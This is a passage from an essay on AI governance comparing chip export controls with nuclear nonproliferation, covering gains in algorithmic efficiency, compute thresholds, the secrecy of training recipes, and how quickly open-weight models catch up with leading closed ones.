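Chips also get steadily cheaper, while fissile material has never had a comparable fall in price. (Basic centrifuges have become easier to build, if Kemp is right, but over half a century.) *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or about four a year. If better recipes account for a factor of three a year, as an older and widely cited estimate suggests, cheaper hardware accounts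 for the remaining factor of about 1.3. Over five years, recipes would become about 240 times more efficient and computing power about four times cheaper. Even with this cautious figure for recipes, improvements in know-how would matter far more than the price of chips.

### Chips as the new fissile material

Belfield takes the nuclear analogy further than most. He proposes an international agency to inspect AI development, like the one that inspects nuclear plants, and a treaty under which only countries that accept its rules could import the most advanced chips. Governments would keep a register of chips, track who holds them and carry out random checks.

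His best argument is that advanced chips come from very few companies. Many steps in making them have only one to three suppliers in the world, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59. Large data centers are also hard to hide. A chip shortage slows a developer's experiments as well as its final training run, so a country that can't buy chips will also find it harder to invent better recipes.

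Better algorithms can replace chips, and Belfield admits that large improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less attractive. He describes a threshold of 100 septillion operations, above which governments would examine a training run. Suppose a model trained just above the threshold has some dangerous ability. If training becomes 6 times as efficient each year, a developer could match that ability two years later with about 2.8 septillion operations, far below the threshold. If it becomes 20 times as efficient each year, a quarter of a septillion would be enough.

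Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few of the largest models. That makes sense if the worry is what the newest models might do. If the worry is a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, raising the threshold would make the problem worse. The threshold would have to fall instead, and it would soon cover ordinary research.

Nuclear safeguards don't have this problem, because physicists can't design a bomb that needs no fissile material. Chip controls can keep a rival behind for as long as they remain effective, but they are much worse at stopping others from gaining abilities that leading AI systems have had for some time.

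### Is there anything left to guard?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories protected their algorithmic secrets so badly that China could easily steal them. He wanted security closer to that of a defense program. Kembery, who expects small and openly available models to escape any system based on computing power, also recommends protecting algorithms and other information.

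Secrecy is more useful for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A stolen bomb design saved the Soviet Union time only to the extent that design was the slower step. A stolen training recipe makes up for a lack of chips, so it most helps a rival that export controls have left short of them. In the invented example above, a leader with ten times the chips and a recipe five times as efficient would lose four-fifths of its advantage if the recipe leaked. Guarding recipes and controlling chips therefore reinforce each other, and publishing recipes openly partly undoes chip controls.

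It is much less clear that anyone can keep the secrets. OpenAI hid how it had trained o1, and DeepSeek published a similar method four months later. Researchers change jobs, and a company that sells access to a model lets its rivals study what the model does. Chinese developers have also chosen to publish some of the best training recipes. Security at the laboratories was poor when Belfield was writing. He reported that no company met the third of five levels on a security scale devised by the research institute RAND, so none was likely to stop a criminal gang from stealing its model.

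Some people who work on AI governance think secrecy comes too late. They argue that experts could see the broad outline of later advances, such as training models to reason step by step, years before anyone made them work. They add that good engineers everywhere know roughly what to try, and that most lack only the money and the desire to try it.

The spending figures count partly against this. If knowing roughly what to try were enough, OpenAI would not have spent nine dollars on other research for every dollar it spent on final training runs. The expensive part is evidently finding which of many plausible ideas work at scale. But a follower with enough chips can run those experiments itself instead of stealing the results, so secrecy only makes catching up more expensive. The cost of catching up will fall as computing gets cheaper, unless the leading labs move on to methods that need still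 larger experiments.

### Accepting that abilities spread

Another response is to expect every new ability to spread and to use the time before it does. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that anything the best models can do is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. It based this on open models that run on a personal computer, so the forecast assumes that developers will keep releasing model weights, which they could stop doing.

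On this view, governments should treat the best closed models as an early warning. Open-weight models have lately taken four to eight months to catch up with them, so when a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, for instance, defenders have about that long to find and fix such flaws. That may be enough time to update a web browser, but not to replace the control systems of a power grid or set up the international agency that Belfield wants, which he thinks could take years or decades.

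The delay would be longer if followers had to train their own models. If training became 6 times more efficient each year, a group with a thousandth of the leader's chips would wait nearly four years to match the leader's current model. If it became 20 times more efficient each year, the group would wait a little over two years. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait slightly. A released or stolen copy of the model would end the wait immediately, so the case for preparing early is strongest for abilities that a single leak could make available to anyone.
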